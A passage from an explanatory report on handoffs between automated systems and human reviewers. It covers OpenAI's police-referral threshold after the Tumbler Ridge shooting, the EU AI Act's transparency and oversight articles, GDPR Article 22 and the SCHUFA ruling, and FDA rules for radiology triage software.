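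OpenAI's test for telling the police still uses the words "imminent and credible", but the company no longer expects a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack in ChatGPT. The company says it would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account under its updated rules, according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. The account did not meet the test as OpenAI applied it in 2025, so referral numbers from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

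OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for an earlier quarter. Readers can't tell whether 200 referrals is far too few or far too many without knowing how many cases reviewers considered, what police found when they followed up, and how many people went on to hurt someone after OpenAI decided not to report them. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report in early 2027, with "relevant data" that it has not yet specified.

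British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court on 21 September 2026. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* lists the accusations as negligence, "aiding and abetting a mass shooting" and selling a defective product. The province wants compensation, including the cost of a new school, and changes to ChatGPT. Families of the victims have sued separately, and their lawyers allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' cases, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

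If that allegation is true, the motive would be discreditable, but the worry behind it would still be reasonable. OpenAI says it limits reports to the police because they intrude on privacy and an unannounced visit can be distressing. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects stricter reporting to catch more innocent people. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he recalls parents who came under suspicion after automated systems reported a photograph of their child in the bath. A novelist or a frightened teenager could easily write things to a chatbot that look like planning.

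### A flood and a threshold

Amazon and OpenAI failed in nearly opposite ways:

| | Amazon's training-data reports | The Tumbler Ridge account |
|---|---|---|
| Human review before the decision | Apparently none | Yes |
| Details the company had | The images and at least some web addresses | The chats and, according to the complaint, a name, email address, IP addresses and rough location |
| What the police could use | Almost nothing, in more than a million reports | Nothing until after the attack |

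OpenAI's unsent report would probably have been much more useful than a typical thin CyberTip, because it could have included who the person was, roughly where she lived and what she had written. Another company, meanwhile, sent out a million reports that contained no good information.

Different incentives help to explain this. US law requires platforms to report any CSAM they find, but allows the report to contain almost no information. Under Canadian privacy law, companies "may" tell the authorities about threats of violence, as Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* explains, so OpenAI could set its own threshold for reporting. Before the shooting, companies risked upsetting a customer with a needless referral, but usually faced no consequences for missing a necessary one. The lawsuits have changed that, and may lead AI companies to report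 anything that could later look bad.

The escalation rule from the discussion of confidence levels shows what such a push might do. Let p be the chance that a flagged user will attack someone, d the chance that a referral prevents the attack, H the harm of an attack and C the cost of a needless police visit. A referral is worthwhile when

p > C / (dH).

If an attack is as bad as 10,000 needless police visits, and a referral prevents one attack in four, the company should report anyone whose chance of attacking is above 1 in 2,500. That threshold is far lower than "imminent". Nobody can estimate such small chances reliably, and people will disagree about the 10,000 figure, but the calculation may help explain why OpenAI's critics find its old threshold hard to defend.

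But d depends on how many reports the police receive. If referrals left officers so little time that only one in 100 prevented an attack, the bar would rise to 1 in 100. Each company that lowers its threshold makes every other company's referrals a little less effective, and d had fallen to zero for the Meta tips that task forces turned away.

A company can keep d high by sending fewer, more complete reports that include the relevant messages, the reason for concern and a way to reach someone who has read the whole conversation. To find out whether that works, it needs the police to tell it what happened with each report. The detective imagined by Grossman and colleagues withholds useful feedback from the platform that sent her the unopened meme, because if she tells the platform how to report better, she might lose the evidence in her next case.

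## What does the law require of the handoff?

Three sets of rules affect what a reviewer receives more directly than the US law on reporting abuse material does. The EU's AI Act requires output that people can interpret and overrule. Under EU data protection law, much depends on how far the machine's output determined the outcome. A US rule for radiology software limits what the software may show.

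### Output that people can interpret

The AI Act sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk fields. The class also includes AI in medical devices and some other regulated products. A monitor for coding agents probably falls outside this class because it assesses software, not people.

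Article 13 requires a system's developer (the "provider") to make it transparent enough for its user (the "deployer") to interpret the output and use it appropriately. RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* also requires the instructions to give "concise, complete, correct and clear" information. Those instructions would be the natural place to say whether "80%" is the chance that this judgement is right or how often the rule behind it is right.

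But the requirement to be complete applies to the instructions. A provider could write complete instructions for a system whose briefings leave out facts like the engineer's message at step 40. A regulator might still argue that nobody can use such briefings appropriately.

The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* suggests using explainability techniques, which help show how a system reached its output, to meet parts of the article. These techniques may satisfy the law without helping the reviewer much. In the house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues, a standard explanation did no better than the prediction alone.

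Article 14 deals with human oversight. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The article prescribes no fields for a handoff record, so the right-hand column below contains suggestions:

| What overseers must be able to do | What could help in a handoff |
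|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | A field for what the system did not check |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The share of past flags at this level that were wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Definitions of the labels, and numbers beside words such as "likely" |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A verdict field where disagreeing takes no more effort than agreeing |
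| Intervene or stop the system | A button that pauses it |

The article names automation bias, particularly for systems that give information or recommendations to people who then decide, which describes nearly every handoff. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the duty as enabling awareness, a modest aim. Raters in the DeepMind experiment saw warnings that the AI's evidence might mislead them, and still relied on it too much. The provider also has little control over some of the causes, such as a deployer that gives one engineer sixty records to clear.

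Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police, migration, border and asylum work, where a false match could do some of its worst harm, is exempt if this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for fields such as credit and employment. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

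### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" had long caused concern. On a narrow reading, a company could escape the article by having an employee click "confirm".

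The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed. Its reasoning, in the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), has five steps:

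1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects.
2. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but uses the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
3. SCHUFA produced the score by automated profiling, which nobody disputed.
4. The score affected the woman significantly, because the German court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.
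5. Producing the score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

The court looked for automation at SCHUFA, where software produced the score, and for effects at the bank, where an employee may have been involved. A process that involves a person can therefore still count as "solely" automated. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the court relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave.

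The CJEU also considered the practical effect of counting only the bank's refusal as the decision. The woman could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates the score.

A score with this much influence is therefore lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on her explicit consent. Even then, she must at least be able to have a human intervene, to give her view and to contest the decision.

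A supplier of triage software could be in SCHUFA's position if its labels concern people and its customers nearly always follow them. Boardman and Lölfing point out in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the credit agency itself must now comply with Article 22. A label's legal status therefore depends on how other organisations use it, which the supplier may not know.

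### What makes the human step count

The judgment sets no threshold for when a decision draws "strongly" on a score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because people there followed the score in almost every credit decision.

In joint guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. On this view, an incomplete handoff record can undermine the review even if the reviewer is diligent.

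A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Suppose a system recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those recommendations are wrong. A perfect reviewer accepts 970 of them and a reviewer who never opens a file accepts all 1,000, so their decisions differ only in the 30 wrong cases. The judgment leaves open whether a bank with the perfect reviewer "draws strongly" on the score.

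The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. A bank could record each reviewer's first judgement, the evidence she opened, and her reasons whether she agrees or disagrees with the system. It could also plant errors to test whether she notices them. A form like the Home Office's, on which officials give an explanation only when they reject the recommendation, would be harder to defend.

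In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what people may learn about such decisions, in a case about a customer refused a mobile phone contract (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). The company must explain, in terms she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula does not meet this duty, but showing how far different data would have changed the result may. The ruling concerns the customer's rights, though the same explanation would be useful in the reviewer's handoff record.

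### A flag and little else

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates radiology triage software as a medical device. In 2017 the company Viz.ai applied to market ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist. The FDA created a new class of device for it in 2018.

FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) contains the rule for this type of software, 21 CFR 892.2080. Software in this class notifies chosen clinicians that an urgent image is ready for review. It does not mark or highlight any place on the original image or remove any case from the reading queue. Software that closes normal chest X-ray cases without a radiologist therefore can't belong to this class.

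The resulting handoff record can be very short. According to a summary reproduced by Innolitics, the chest X-ray tool Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage gives a notification that is either "flag" or blank. Other products show slightly more. Viz AAA, which looks for swelling in the main artery of the abdomen, also produces compressed preview images, but they are not for use in diagnosis.

The FDA's first concern is delay. If the software fails to flag an urgent image, treatment may come late, and if it flags too many images, other patients wait longer. Suppose twenty scans are waiting and each takes ten minutes to read. Moving the last scan to the front saves that patient 190 minutes but delays each of the other nineteen by ten, so the total wait is unchanged. The move is worthwhile only if the flagged patient is more urgent than the others. Makers must therefore show that their software provides effective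 triage, for instance by getting clinicians to important images sooner. Yet according to *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, researchers still lack a quantitative estimate of the time saved for patients who have the disease.

The FDA's order gives no separate reason for banning marks. The most likely reason is another risk the FDA listed, that clinicians might use a triage tool to interpret the image or help make a diagnosis. A maker that wants to direct attention to part of an image can apply under a different class, medical image analyzers, so the rule separates two kinds of product rather than banning marks altogether.

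Limiting the output has not prevented misuse. In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter about tools like ContaCT, FDA warned that clinicians might not realise the software is only for setting priorities, and that relying on it for diagnosis could lead to injury or death. An unflagged scan may still show a blockage, and some products don't examine every artery in the brain. The absence of a flag can therefore mean that the software found nothing or that it didn't check, and the reviewer can't tell which without reading the product's documentation.

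Under the rule, the radiologist also sees the system's verdict without the evidence for it, whereas the DeepMind raters did best on doubtful cases when they saw evidence and no verdict. The comparison is imperfect, because the radiologist has the whole image and must read it anyway. But a mark on the image might save time on a subtle finding, and radiologists lose that benefit so that triage stays separate from diagnosis.

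### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The limits on triage software remain in place after a recent challenge to the wider system. In October 2025 a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, asked the FDA to exempt some products from review before sale if the maker already had clearance for a similar one. The company's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* blames regulation for the low use of AI in US radiology, which it puts at around 1% of diagnostic tasks. Harrison.ai would benefit from looser rules, but a shortage of radiologists makes harm from delay a fair concern.

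The FDA refused the petition for a 510(k) exemption on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the petition relied on radiologists to notice harmful changes in the software by looking at the images. The FDA replied that they often can't. For example, a radiologist reading a mammogram may need a biopsy to find out whether the software's warning was right. The agency in effect refused to accept a radiologist's reading as a substitute for testing the software. The petition concerned review before sale, so granting it would not by itself have allowed triage software to mark images.

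Newer products would give reviewers a draft report rather than just a flag. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes Aidoc's First Read, which writes preliminary report text from chest X-rays. In November, Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its report-drafting software. The designation can speed up the FDA's review but doesn't permit sale. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices, including a competence test loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. It has not yet turned these ideas into rules.

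### One record under three approaches

Suppose a bank's software sends an employee the record "high risk of default, 80%". The two EU laws could both apply to it, and the US approach can be imagined for comparison:

| | AI Act | GDPR, Article 22 | US triage rule, if it covered loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal question | Can the employee interpret and overrule the record? | Does the record in practice settle the outcome? | What does the software show? |
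| Effect on the record | It needs a clear meaning for "80%" and a way to disagree | It needs enough evidence for the employee to decide for herself | It shrinks to "read this application first" |
| What could still go wrong | She understands the score and accepts it without checking | She overrules a few easy cases and follows the rest | She treats an application without a flag as safe |

An inspector could check compliance with the US rule by looking at the screen. For the AI Act, she would need to examine the manual and the controls, and perhaps ask employees what they think the score means. Article 22 is the hardest to apply, because she would need to know what employees do with the score, but it comes closest to what the experiments on reviewers measure.

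From August 2028, a radiology triage tool sold in both the United States and the EU may have to show only a flag in the United States and give EU hospitals output they can interpret. A maker could probably meet both requirements with one design if its instructions stated which conditions, arteries and types of scan the software checks, so that radiologists would know what the absence of a flag means.
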